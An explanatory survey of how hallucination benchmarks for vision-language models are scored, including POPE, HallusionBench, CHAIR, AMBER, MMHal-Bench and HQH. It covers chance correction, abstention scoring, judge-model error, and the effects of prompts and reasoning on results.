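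Scoring programs can mark even a one-word answer incorrectly. Some compare the probabilities of the tokens for "yes" and "no" instead of reading the model's text. A model's vocabulary can contain several tokens for the same word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B always answered with a capitalised form that starts with a space. A program that compared only the lower-case forms without a space counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers on the adversarial set as "yes". This raised the yes-rate from 45.2% to 76.0% and lowered F1 from 82.2% to 76.1%, although the model's answers were the same.

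That 6.1-point difference is larger than the improvement five of six papers report on this set for their methods of reducing hallucination. None of the six describes its method for reading the answers, so readers can't tell whether the problem affected the results. A yes-rate of 76% on a balanced test should at least lead a researcher to check the marking.

Scores called "POPE" can also come from different sets of questions. *Beyond Logits* (2026), for example, uses more than 20,000 questions from three photo collections. POPE scores are now so high that they barely separate models. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) measured accuracies of 94% to 98% for seven open models. Two of these models lost only about three points when the team deleted three quarters of the visual tokens.

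### HallusionBench: the same question about an original and an edit

A model that says "yes" too often can still get half of POPE right. HallusionBench makes this harder by asking the same question about several versions of a picture. Guan and colleagues collected 165 original images and had people make 181 edited ones, for a total of 346. The edits include flipping pictures, reversing sequences and changing text, objects or colours. The test has 1,129 yes/no questions, counting the same question about two versions as two questions.

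Of these, 591 make sense only with a picture, such as whether two orange circles are the same size. The other 538 are about charts, tables, maps and text, and a model might know the answers already, for instance whether New Mexico is larger than Texas. The team also asked 178 of those with no image at all. They then calculated three kinds of accuracy:

- Over all questions: the share of the 1,129 answers that are correct.
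- Per figure: the share of images for which the model gets every question right.
- Per question pair: the share of questions that the model gets right on every version of the image. This is paired accuracy, although many of the "pairs" contain three versions.

Guan and colleagues show a model two circles and ask whether the right one is the same size as the left one, larger or smaller. Suppose the circles are equal in the original image and the right one is larger in the edited one. A model that has memorised the illusion gives the answer "same size" for both images.

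| Question about the right circle | Correct for the original | Correct for the edit | The model's answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the same size? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it larger? | No | Yes | No |
| Is it smaller? | No | No | No |

The model gets four of six answers right (67%), one of two figures (50%) and one of three question pairs (33%). It passes one pair without detecting the edit, because the circle isn't smaller in either version and the correct answer is therefore the same for both. A model that always says "yes" would get two of the six answers right but fail every figure and every pair.

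GPT-4V's published results, from October 2023, happen to be close to those of this imaginary model.

| Model | Who graded the answers | All questions | Per figure | Per question pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | People | 67.58% | 44.22% | 31.42% |
| GPT-4V | GPT-4 | 65.28% | 39.88% | 28.79% |
| Claude 3 | GPT-4 | 56.86% | 28.61% | 21.76% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | GPT-4 | 46.94% | 24.86% | 10.55% |
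| Random answers | GPT-4 | 45.96% | 18.21% | 15.60% |

With human grading, GPT-4V got 763 of 1,129 answers, 153 of 346 figures and 143 of 455 question pairs right. The same answers can therefore suggest that it usually succeeds or usually fails, depending on which score is reported. Memorised answers explain only some of the failures, since Guan and colleagues attribute 21.86% of them to language hallucination and 46.17% to misreading the picture.

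Random guessing gets 50% of single yes/no questions right on average, but only 25% of pairs (½ × ½) and 12.5% of groups of three. If all of HallusionBench's groups have two or three versions, a guesser should pass about 19% of them, slightly more than the random answers in the table did. LLaVA-1.5 did a little better than those random answers on single questions but clearly worse on pairs, because it tended to say "yes". When the correct answer changes between two versions, a model that always says "yes" gets exactly one right, so it scores 50% on single questions but 0% on pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing.

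Single accuracy doesn't determine paired accuracy. A model that answers 75% of individual questions correctly could pass anywhere from 50% of the pairs, if it never gets both questions in a pair wrong, to 75%, if it always gets both wrong or both right. The gap between the two measures therefore shows how often a model's errors fall in the same pair.

In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) report single and paired accuracy together with the yes-rate, which helps to explain the gap between the two scores. On HallusionBench's questions with images, the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 had a single accuracy of 45.64% and a paired accuracy of 9.77%. It said "yes" 89.80% of the time, although "yes" was correct for only 42.17% of the questions. On Winoground, a test with captions that differ only in word order, its accuracy was 53.38%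 on single questions and 7.38% on pairs, with a yes-rate of 95.38%. A yes-rate is hard to interpret without the true share of "yes" answers, since a rate of 60% would be fine if 60% of the correct answers were "yes".

Some HallusionBench scores are published without naming the measure. LLM Stats' *Hallusion Bench*, an online leaderboard, ranks Qwen3.5-27B first with "a score of 0.700". Compared with GPT-4V's 2023 result on the same measure, that is barely an improvement if the score is accuracy over all questions, but more than double if it is paired accuracy.

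### Multiple choice: where the right answer stands

More options make a lucky guess less likely, but models often pick an option because of its position or letter. Researchers can detect this by rotating the options. For the five-legged dog, the options might be "five, four, six, not listed" in the first run, then "four, six, not listed, five", and so on until each option has been in every position once. A model that always picks A is right in one of the four runs.

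When a question is repeated with its answer options rotated, there are two common ways to score the runs. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish VLM test, gives credit only if the model is right in every rotation. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) averages over the rotations instead, arguing that the strict rule makes it almost impossible to get a question right by chance. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average under the second method but only 0.4% under the strict rule.

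The strict rule also penalizes occasional errors. If a model is right 90% of the time in each of four rotations and its errors are independent, it passes only 66% of the questions. In *Evaluating Visual and Cultural Interpretation* (2024), the strict rule reduced VLMs' accuracy by between 16.9% and 30.4% of its original value. At those rates, a score of 80% would fall to between 56% and 66%.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show that position bias has two parts. The flip rate is the share of questions for which the model's chosen option changes when the order does. The skew is how unevenly those changing answers fall on the letters. If every option appears equally often in every position, then

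unevenness of all answers = flip rate × skew

where unevenness is the standard deviation of the shares that A, B, C and D receive, and skew is the same quantity for the changing answers alone. Suppose one model changes its answer on 30% of questions and picks A in 40% of those answers. Another changes its answer on only 10% of questions but picks A in 70% of those answers. Both pick A 29.5% of the time overall, so a simple count of letters can't tell them apart, though the order matters for three times as many questions in the first case.

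Ok and colleagues tested text-only language models, but the arithmetic is the same for VLMs. They also warn that a stable answer can be wrong. This matters for counterfactual images, because a model that picks "four" for the five-legged dog wherever that option appears in the list has a flip rate of zero. Rotating the options removes the effect of their position, but not the effect of the model's prior that dogs have four legs.

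*GYROval* (2026) concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy for option-order bias in models that researchers can reach only through a company's interface. Telling a model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias.

Rotating the answer options doesn't correct for differences in their length either. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) had models match photos of birds to written descriptions. GPT-4o chose correctly 71.17% of the time when all the descriptions were long. Its accuracy rose to 92.83% when only the correct one was long and fell to 45.17% when only the correct one was short. Test builders should therefore keep the options about equally long.

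### The "not listed" option

FREAK's "not listed" option is never correct, but it can draw a model away from the right answer. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues added "None of the above" to the bird questions, InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 55.7%.

When this option replaced the right description and so became the correct choice, Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked it only 3.2% of the time and InternVL2.5-8B 17.7%. Both models picked it almost every time on an easy set of dog questions whose wrong options came from unrelated subjects. Models seem to choose this option only when none of the others is plausible, and on a counterfactual image the usual answer is always plausible.

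*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about videos for which "None of the above" was the correct answer. The model chose it between 18.2% and 29.6% of the time, depending on its position among the options. The average, 24.9%, is about what random choice among four options would give. A model that rarely picks "not listed" on FREAK may therefore be ignoring the option rather than rejecting it as wrong. Including some questions for which "not listed" is correct would show whether the model can use it.

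### Correcting for chance

A score of 60% is poor on yes/no questions and fairly good with four options. To compare them, researchers can rescale accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

With four options, random guessing gets 25% right, so an accuracy of 62.5% becomes a chance-corrected score of (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5. On yes/no questions, a model needs 75% accuracy to get the same score.

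The formula works well for a model that either can identify the right answer or guesses evenly. Suppose a model can identify the right answer to 60% of the questions and always picks A for the rest. Its average accuracy over the four rotations is 60% + 10% = 70%, and the corrected score is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.6, the share it answers without guessing.

After correction for chance, GPT-4V's accuracy over all HallusionBench questions is 0.35. Its paired accuracy is 0.09 if chance is 25%, 0.15 if it is 19%, and 0.19 if it is the published random result of 15.60%. The correction brings the two scores closer, but they still differ, and measuring the gap well depends heavily on an accurate figure for chance.

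Deceptive images break the assumption that guesses are spread evenly across the options, because they draw models towards a particular wrong answer. The five models in VLMBias got 23.74% of the altered optical illusions right, where guessing would give about 50%, so their corrected score is −0.53. A negative score means that something is steering the models away from the right answer, not that they have less information than a guesser. Accuracy can't identify what is steering them.

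### What bias rate adds

Bias rate shows whether a model's errors come from its prior. Imagine two models that both get 40% of counterfactual images right. The first gives the usual answer to 55% of the images and some other wrong answer to 5%, while the second gives the usual answer to 20% and other wrong answers to 40%. They have the same accuracy, but the first model's errors come mostly from following its prior, and the second's mostly from miscounting or misreading.

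On a yes/no question, the bias rate adds almost no information beyond the error rate. There is only one wrong answer, so if the test's builder has made it the usual one, the two rates are the same. HallusionBench avoids this problem by comparing a model's answers about the original image and the edited one. A test that offers three or more options, or lets the model answer with any number, can measure bias within a single image.

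A bias rate also needs a baseline. With four options, a random guesser picks the usual answer 25% of the time, so a bias rate of 25% is no evidence of a prior. A low rate does not prove good vision either. A model that picked "not listed" for every FREAK question would have a bias rate of 0% but also an accuracy of 0%, so papers should report both.

### How to score "I am not sure"

Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 yes/no questions correctly without guessing. It can respond "I am not sure" to the other 40, or it can guess and get about 20 right. The scoring rule determines which approach gets the higher score.

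| Rule for "I am not sure" | Says so 40 times | Guesses 40 times |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as wrong | 60% | 80% |
| Left out of the total | 100% | 80% |
| Counts as correct | 100% | 80% |
| Scores 0, while a wrong answer loses one point | 60 points | 60 points |

Most tests count an unsure answer as wrong. Guessing then can't lower a model's score, so a model that always picks an answer will do better than an equally knowledgeable one that admits doubt. Leaving unsure answers out of the score favors models that hold back, because a model could answer only the easiest questions and score 100%. Researchers who leave them out need to report how many questions the model answered.

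Deducting points for wrong answers removes the reward for blind guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). This threshold is 50% when c = 1 and 75% when c = 3, which might suit a medical test. With four options, a penalty of one third of a point makes random guessing score zero on average. If the model answers every question, its average score then equals accuracy corrected for chance.

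HallusionBench uses different scoring rules for questions with and without an image. If the model sees an image and gives an unclear answer, the answer is marked wrong. If a question about a chart or map comes without the image, Guan and colleagues accept uncertainty as correct, because they want to measure hallucination rather than general knowledge. A right answer from memory also counts, so the model loses the point only by stating something false. The rule is reasonable, but it makes "I am not sure" a safe answer to all 178 questions without an image. A model that gave this answer to every question would score 15.8% overall and 0% on question pairs, because each of these groups includes at least one question with an image.

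The rule doesn't apply in every version of the test. EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks, uses only the 951 questions that have an image and prompts models to answer "YES or NO without an explanation". An EvalScope score therefore doesn't measure whether a model admits that it can't see a chart, and it isn't directly comparable with the scores in the original paper.

Models may not choose "unknown" even when a test allows it. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as a third answer to POPE and removed the images. Six of the seven models never chose it, and the other, InternVL3-8B, chose it 11% of the time. When the researchers instead covered the images in heavy noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" for 81% of the questions and Gemma-3-12B for 78%, but four of the other five hardly ever did.

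The format of a question can also affect how often a model declines to answer. In *VisionTrap* (2025), a test of questions that the picture can't answer, GPT-4o declined 57.1% of the questions in one category when given answer options and 89.2% when given none. Listing options may imply that one of them is right.

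## Scoring free descriptions

Many different descriptions of a picture can be right, so a program can't simply compare a chatbot's reply with an answer key. Researchers have to decide which statements to check, and against what. Programs that look up object names are inexpensive to run, but they check only statements about which objects are in the picture. AI models used as judges can check any kind of statement, but they also make mistakes.

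### CHAIR: the share of objects that are not there

In one photo, a woman is talking on a phone, and a captioning model added that she was sitting on a bench. There was no bench. CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption resembles human ones, gave this caption 0.87 and gave a caption without the bench only 0.54. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, used this example to show why captions needed a separate score for false objects. Their score, CHAIR, has two forms:

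- CHAIRi (per object) = false objects mentioned / all objects mentioned
- CHAIRs (per caption) = captions with at least one false object / all captions

The caption with the bench mentions three objects (the woman, the phone and the bench), so its CHAIRi is 1/3. Its CHAIRs is 1, because one false object is enough to fail the whole caption.

The program recognises the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels. It turns plurals into singulars, uses a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person, and doesn't count "hot dog" as a dog. An object counts as present if it appears in either COCO's labels or a human-written caption for the photo. Both sources are necessary because the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, and people leave many objects out of their captions.

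Suppose a photo of a park contains eight of these kinds of object: a person, a dog, a frisbee, a bench, a bicycle, a backpack, a car and a kite. One model writes, "A man throws a frisbee to a dog." Another model's description includes an umbrella that isn't in the photo: "A man throws a frisbee to a dog near a bench. A bicycle and a backpack lie on the grass, and behind them is a car, next to an open umbrella."

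| | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|
| Objects mentioned | 3 | 8 |
| True objects mentioned | 3 | 7 |
| CHAIRi | 0/3 = 0% | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| CHAIRs | 0% | 100% |
| Share of the photo's eight objects mentioned | 37.5% | 87.5% |

The long description does worse on both forms of CHAIR, although it correctly names more than twice as many objects.

Length affects CHAIRs most. If each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a caption with three objects contains an error 14% of the time and one with 15 objects 54% of the time. This makes it hard to tell from old and new results which model perceives images more accurately. The best captioning model of 2018 put a false object in 7.4% of its captions, which were about a sentence long. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form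 Steering*, Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026) measured 47.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B when they asked it for detailed descriptions of up to 140 tokens.

Researchers still use CHAIR, and some now report it for more than one description length, as *VIGOR* (2026) does. Readers also need to check whether a paper reports the per-object or the per-caption figure, because the per-caption figure is usually larger. The labels can confuse the two. *OPERA* (2023), for example, explains the "i" as "image-level", although it originally stood for object instances.

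### AMBER: how much of the picture the description covers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, added a measure of what a description leaves out. Annotators listed every visible object in 1,004 images, including background objects such as the floor, and the lists cover 337 kinds of object. Models received the prompt "Describe this image." The test scores their descriptions in four ways:

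- CHAIR: the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, as in CHAIRi
- Cover: true objects mentioned / all objects listed for the image
- Hal: the share of descriptions with at least one false object, as in CHAIRs
- Cog: the share of mentioned objects that are on a second list, of absent things that the annotators thought a model was likely to imagine

| Model | CHAIR | Cover | Hal | Cog |
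|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6% | 67.1% | 30.7% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5% | 49.4% | 23.6% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8% | 51.0% | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6% | 63.0% | 65.3% | 11.3% |

Qwen-VL scored better than GPT-4V on Hal, but GPT-4V named about two thirds of the objects while Qwen-VL named only half, and a smaller share of the objects GPT-4V named were false. MiniGPT-4 also named many of the objects, but most of its descriptions included a false one. When the team cut descriptions off at different points, Cover and Hal both rose with length.

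However, AMBER's overall score leaves out Cover. It is the average of 1 − CHAIR and the F1 score from a separate set of yes/no questions, so a model can still raise its score by describing less.

AMBER also calculates CHAIR differently from the original. The original pools the objects from all captions, while AMBER scores each description and averages the results (*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, 2025). For the two park descriptions, pooling gives 1/11, or 9.1%, and averaging gives 6.25%.

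The trade-off between errors and coverage matters most for claims of reduced hallucination. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods for reducing hallucination in three small VLMs. Lower hallucination tended to come with lower coverage, with a correlation of 0.73 between CHAIRs and the share of objects mentioned, and of 0.70 between AMBER's Hal and Cover. Two of the six methods, though, reduced CHAIR without losing coverage.

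Jana and colleagues argue that a fair comparison has to keep coverage, the share of objects mentioned, close to its original level, because shortening captions is enough to lower CHAIRs. In their results, the amount of coverage lost when CHAIRs falls varies. One existing method, SPIN, cut Qwen-VL-Chat's CHAIRs from 46.6% to 31.0%, while coverage fell only from 75.6% to 72.4%. Shorter captions alone probably wouldn't lower CHAIRs that much with so little loss of coverage.

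Another option is to combine the two measures. The harmonic mean of 1 − CHAIRi and coverage is 0.55 for the short park description and 0.88 for the long one, which reverses their ranking. *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) uses a score of this kind with an adjustable weight. The right weight depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of visually impaired people in which some preferred fuller captions and others preferred more accurate ones.

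### What lists of objects miss

An invented umbrella raises a model's CHAIR, but an invented lamp post doesn't, because lamp posts are not among COCO's 80 kinds of object. Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, built OpenCHAIR to remove this limit. As Bai and colleagues describe it, an image generator draws pictures from captions that mention a wide variety of objects. A language model then checks each object in the tested model's description. Its verdict can be "real", "hallucinated" or "uncertain", and according to *AdaIAT* (2026) the score leaves out the uncertain ones:

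OpenCHAIR = hallucinated objects / (hallucinated objects + real objects)

*ALOHa* (2024) also uses a language model to pick out the objects, then matches them by meaning with objects known to be in the picture. It correctly identified 13.6% more false objects than CHAIR in COCO captions and 30.8% more in a collection with objects outside COCO's categories.

Simple programs also misread words. AMBER's program can mistake the colour "orange" for the fruit, or count the "water" in "water bottle" as a hallucinated object.

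Even with a longer list or a better reader, the scoring checks only whether objects are present. Deceptive images usually alter something else, such as a count, a colour, a position or a word. One picture in FREAK shows a traffic light with red at the bottom and green at the top. A model that describes it as an ordinary traffic light with red at the top has named a real object, so its CHAIR score is zero. AMBER's annotators recorded attributes, such as number and colour, and whether objects touch each other. But AMBER tests these only with yes/no questions, because a free description may not mention them.

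### A five-legged dog described as "a dog on grass"

The five-legged dog shows how much a description can leave out. COCO's list includes dogs and frisbees but not legs or grass, so CHAIR scores four possible descriptions as follows:

| Description | Is anything false? | CHAIRi | The fifth leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog on grass" | No | 0% | Left out |
| "A dog standing on its four legs on grass" | Yes | 0% | Misreported |
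| "A five-legged dog on grass" | No | 0% | Reported |
| "A dog on grass with a frisbee" | Yes | 50% | Left out |

CHAIR can't distinguish the first three. Coverage can't either, because if the annotators list a dog and grass, "a dog on grass" covers everything they listed.

If a model describes a picture of a five-legged dog as "a dog on grass", it hasn't visually hallucinated, since the description states nothing false. Rohrbach and colleagues point out that captions are summaries and aren't expected to mention everything. Yet most people would surely mention a fifth leg, and readers of this description will imagine four. The omission suggests that the model either missed the extra leg or treated it as unimportant, but we can't tell which from the description.

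A direct question requires the model to answer about a detail that a description could omit. The same model may well answer "four" when asked how many legs the animal has, as the commercial models in VLMBias nearly always did. Those models could have had a hallucination rate close to zero on descriptions of the same pictures. Anyone who tests descriptions of deceptive images should therefore record whether each description reports, misreports or omits the altered detail, and then ask about that detail in a fresh conversation.

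### MMHal-Bench: a judge with a scale from 0 to 6

A judge model can mark "four legs" as false if it is given the information that the dog has five. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses a judge model to score answers to MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open questions about photographs. The eight types of question include counting, colour and shape, position, and things that are not in the picture. The team wrote questions that made an early version of LLaVA hallucinate, so the test is harder on that model than on others.

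The judge, GPT-4, doesn't get the photo. It receives the names of objects in it, the question, a reference answer written by a person, and the reply. It explains its view briefly and then chooses a rating:

| Rating | How informative the reply is | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Very informative, with good analysis or reasoning | No |
| 5 | Very informative | No |
| 4 | Somewhat informative | No |
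| 3 | Not informative | No |
| 2 | Very informative | Yes |
| 1 | Somewhat informative | Yes |
| 0 | Not informative | Yes |

The test's hallucination rate is the share of replies with a hallucination, meaning those rated below 3. The average rating also rewards detail, so a model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other. After training on human preferences, the larger LLaVA model's average rating rose from 2.43 to 2.53, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 55% to 57%.

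The judge's instructions explicitly allow omissions. In one example, the question is where a photo was taken, and a sign in the photo welcomes visitors to Houston. A reply that the place is an airport whose location can't be determined doesn't count as a hallucination. An uninformative reply with no false claims gets a 3, which is higher than the score for a detailed reply with one false claim. Sun, Shen and colleagues warn that short or evasive replies can score well.

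If the question were "Describe this image" and the reference answer mentioned the dog's five legs, "a dog on grass" would get a 3 or 4, and a detailed description of a four-legged dog would get at most a 2. If the reference said only that a dog is standing on grass, the judge would have no reason to object to "four legs". Reference answers for deceptive images therefore need to state the altered detail.

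GAVIE, another test from 2023, also has a language model score how far replies hallucinate.

### Checking claims one by one

A judge can split a reply into claims and check each one instead of grading the reply as a whole. "A dog with four legs stands on grass next to a frisbee" makes four claims: that there is a dog, that it has four legs, that it is on grass, and that a frisbee is next to it. For the image of the five-legged dog without a frisbee, the claims about the legs and the frisbee are false, and CHAIR would catch only the one about the frisbee.

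Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, applied this idea to answers that contain more than the question asked for. Their test, HQH, has 4,000 open questions, 500 for each of eight types: existence, count, colour, action, position, comparison, environment and text. The judge first decides whether the main answer means the same as the reference answer, then counts any other claims that contradict the image. For N replies, let w be 1 if a reply's main answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let e be the number of extra false claims in that reply. The three scores are:

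- Main hallucination rate = (sum of w over all replies) / N
- Extra false claims per reply = (sum of e over all replies) / N
- Overall hallucination rate = (number of replies with w = 1 or e > 0) / N

Suppose we ask four models how many legs the five-legged dog has. The first reply is "five". The second is also "five", but it mentions a ball that isn't in the image. The third is "four". The fourth is also "four", and it mentions a collar and a leash that aren't in the image. Two of the four replies get the number of legs wrong, so the main rate is 50%. The replies contain three extra false claims, or 0.75 per reply. Three of the four replies contain at least one false claim of either kind, so the overall rate is 75%.

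The published results date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o made errors in 37.0% of its replies, the lowest overall rate of the models tested.

| Model | Main rate | Extra false claims per reply | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 0.22 | 37.0% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 40.1% | 0.04 | 40.3% |
| GLM-4V-9B | 32.1% | 0.44 | 42.2% |

GLM-4V-9B answered the questions slightly better than GPT-4o. But in about 10% of its replies, it gave the right main answer and added something false, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. Qwen-VL-7B seldom added anything false. GLM-4V-9B would rank first of the three on a test that marks only the main answer, but it ranks last on the overall hallucination rate.

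HQH's main hallucination rate counts every wrong answer, whether or not it follows a prior. Under its formula, even "I can't tell" counts as a hallucination if the reference gives an answer, whereas MMHal-Bench would accept it. For free answers in FREAK, Yin and colleagues give the judge both the true answer and the usual one, and have it sort each reply as correct, a common-sense error or another error. This gives a bias rate as well as an accuracy, and the judge only has to compare short texts.

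### How judge models err

Sun, Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether replies from two models contained hallucinations. But in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), researchers disagreed with the judge's score in about 20% of the MMHal-Bench cases they inspected. The judge had passed some replies with hallucinations and failed some valid ones. The researchers had picked cases that models commonly won or lost, not a random sample, so 20% isn't an estimate for the whole test.

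They attributed the problem to the judge not seeing the photo. A reference answer can't list everything in a photo, so a text-only judge has to guess whether an unlisted detail is real. They therefore showed GPT-4o the photo as well. Yan and colleagues used a text-only judge for HQH, citing evidence that a language model with a detailed description can judge better than a model that sees the image. A text-only judge has a further advantage with deceptive images, because a judge that sees the five-legged dog may also count four legs and mark the correct answer as false. A written reference that mentions five legs protects against this error, but it doesn't help the judge catch false claims about the rest of the picture.

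Scores on a scale are also unstable. Yan and colleagues ran GAVIE twice on the same models. LLaVA-1.5-13B came first both times, but each run's second-place model was missing from the other run's top five. Some of this difference may come from the models' answers, which also varied between runs. Yan and colleagues argue that language models can't yet grade degrees of hallucination consistently, and that deciding whether two answers match is easier.

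The choice of judge still mattered in 2026. Two judges gave Seed-2.0-Lite scores 14 points apart on PVFH-Bench's loaded questions, and people often disagreed with Jain and colleagues' automatic judge about which answers were wrong. Jana and colleagues graded MMHal-Bench with GPT-4o instead of the original GPT-4, so their scores may differ from the 2023 scores partly because of the judge.

A judge's errors distort a comparison even when they affect all models equally. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 20% of replies, whether or not they contain a hallucination. A model that hallucinates in 10% of its replies will get a measured rate of 26%, and one that hallucinates in 40% will get 44%, so the measured gap is 18 points instead of 30. If the judge also marks one model's style more harshly, as Gemini did with some of GPT-4o's cautious replies in HaloQuest, the models' ranking can change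 too.

In *OVFact*, Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues (2025) check long captions with programs that locate the described things in the image, and report better agreement with people than earlier measures achieved. Their method needs no reference answers, but a program that locates a dog may not count its legs. For deceptive images, a person still has to write down what was changed and grade a sample of each model's replies by hand to see how often the judge is wrong.

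## Running the models: instructions, reasoning and visual tools

Even with the same questions and scoring rule, a model's score depends on how the tester runs it. On FREAK, the open model MiMo-VL scored 41.86% when it answered directly, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 38.10%. With reasoning switched on, Gemini rose to 40.02% and MiMo-VL fell to 37.68%, which reversed their order. Readers therefore need to know the settings used to produce a score.

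### The settings to report

Sun and colleagues publish a full list of settings for PriVE-Bench, their test using counterfactual images, and the list is a good example for other reports. The table combines this list with settings that mattered in other tests.

| Setting | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The full version name and date, and whether the tester used a programming interface or a chat app | A company can change the model behind a familiar name |
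| System prompt and question | The exact wording, with any warnings or worked examples | FREAK warns models of uncommon images, while PriVE-Bench reminds them of the usual fact |
| Reasoning | On or off, with the effort level or token limit | It reversed the order of two models on FREAK |
| Image resolution | The size in pixels of the picture sent | Mean accuracy on VLMBias differed by about three points between the smallest and largest sizes |
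| Tools | Which ones the model had, and how often it used them | A model may ignore a tool that would help |
| Sampling temperature | The value, or the developer's default | At 0, a model picks the most probable token each time; higher values make its answers vary |
| Repeats | The number of runs and the spread of scores | One run can't show how much of a small difference is chance |

A report should also state the limit on output length and how failed runs are scored. Sun and colleagues exclude network errors from the total, along with replies that are still empty after a retry, and count them separately. This is fair if failures are random, but if a model runs out of tokens while reasoning about the hardest pictures, excluding those pictures raises its score.

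### Warnings and blurred surroundings

Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted. They also tried warning models that some of CounterCount's images were digitally altered and telling them to "count only what you actually see".

The warning raised mean accuracy on the edited pictures by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Blurring raised it by the same amount, and each change lowered the share of usual answers by 4.8 points. Other errors rose by only about half a point, so almost all of the net shift was from usual answers to correct ones. The warning had little effect on ordinary pictures, which suggests that models told to expect something odd weren't simply avoiding the usual number.

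The warning made almost no difference to people, who scored 97.5% without it and 97.8% with it. If the models could count these parts well and had just assumed that the pictures were ordinary, the warning should have helped them far more. Vo and colleagues got similar results with 2025 models. Prompts to double-check the answer, or to rely only on details in the image, improved accuracy slightly, and telling models to locate each item before counting didn't help significantly.

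A four-point difference can change the ranking of models with similar scores, so a comparison is only fair if every model gets the same warning or none does. But a four-point difference is too small to explain why one test gives 90% and another 20%.

Blurring can help diagnose errors, but it is impractical for ordinary use because someone first has to mark the parts that matter. Its effect was much smaller than the 21-point gain that Vo and colleagues got by removing backgrounds, perhaps partly because a blurred animal is often still recognisable. The models in VLMBias also had more room to improve, since they got only 17% right with the backgrounds in place.

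Testers can also intervene inside the network of an open model. Alzahrani and colleagues increased 14 models' attention to the visual tokens showing the counted parts, and mean accuracy rose by 3.3 points. They compared 12 versions of this change on the test images and kept the best one for each model, so the gain on new images would probably be smaller.

### Why studies of reasoning disagree

Testers commonly make a model reason before it answers either by asking an ordinary model to write out its thinking step by step or by switching on a reasoning mode that the developer trained into the model. The three main tests of counterfactual images give conflicting results on whether either method helps.

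| Test | Comparison | Accuracy | Usual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterCount | Trained reasoning off and on, four models | Up 3.8 points on average | Down 3.2 points |
| FREAK | Direct answers and step-by-step prompting, seven models | Down 4.4 points on average | Up for all seven |
| FREAK | Less and more trained reasoning, four models | Down 1.2 points on average | Up for two, down for two |
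| VLMBias | Shorter and longer reasoning, three models | Rises to about 40%, then falls | Down as reasoning gets longer |

The tests disagree partly because models reason in different ways. All seven models that Yin and colleagues prompted to think step by step lost accuracy, from 0.84 points for InternVL3-38B to 8.23 for Phi-4-multimodal. Trained reasoning had a smaller and less consistent effect. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 1.92 points, hardly changed GLM-4.5V's and lowered MiMo-VL's by 4.18. The fourth model, o3, lost 2.15 points, but it reasoned in both runs, at "low" effort in one and "high" in the other.

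The step-by-step prompt contained a mistake, but that isn't the main cause of the losses from step-by-step prompting. In the prompt's worked example, about a teapot, the reasoning places the handle on the side, but the answer gives the letter of a different option. Yin and colleagues also tested five models on the multiple-choice questions using a second prompt, whose example was correct. All five still did worse than with direct answers, and four did worse than with the faulty prompt.

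To find out where the reasoning went wrong, the team interrupted it after each sentence, added "So I will choose" and read off the probability of the correct option. In more than 70% of cases, the model favoured a wrong option from the start, and further reasoning strengthened that choice. In the others, it began with the right answer and switched after writing something false about the picture. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, which was trained to reason, switched between options more often, but about 77% of its errors also began with a wrong choice that never changed. This kind of reasoning adds text but no new view of the image, so a model that misreads the picture at first can easily go on to produce text that supports its mistake.

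Whether reasoning helps also depends on the task. In VLMBias, the three models with trained reasoning got 26.74% to 44.10% of the chess and xiangqi questions right, while the two without it got about 9%. On questions about animal legs, the three reasoning models scored below 1%, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 9.52%. A chessboard may suit written reasoning because a model can go through it rank by rank and compare each square with the standard position. But these were different models, so the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well than switching it on and off in one model would. Reasoning can also make results much worse, as it did on PVFH-Bench's loaded questions about absent objects.

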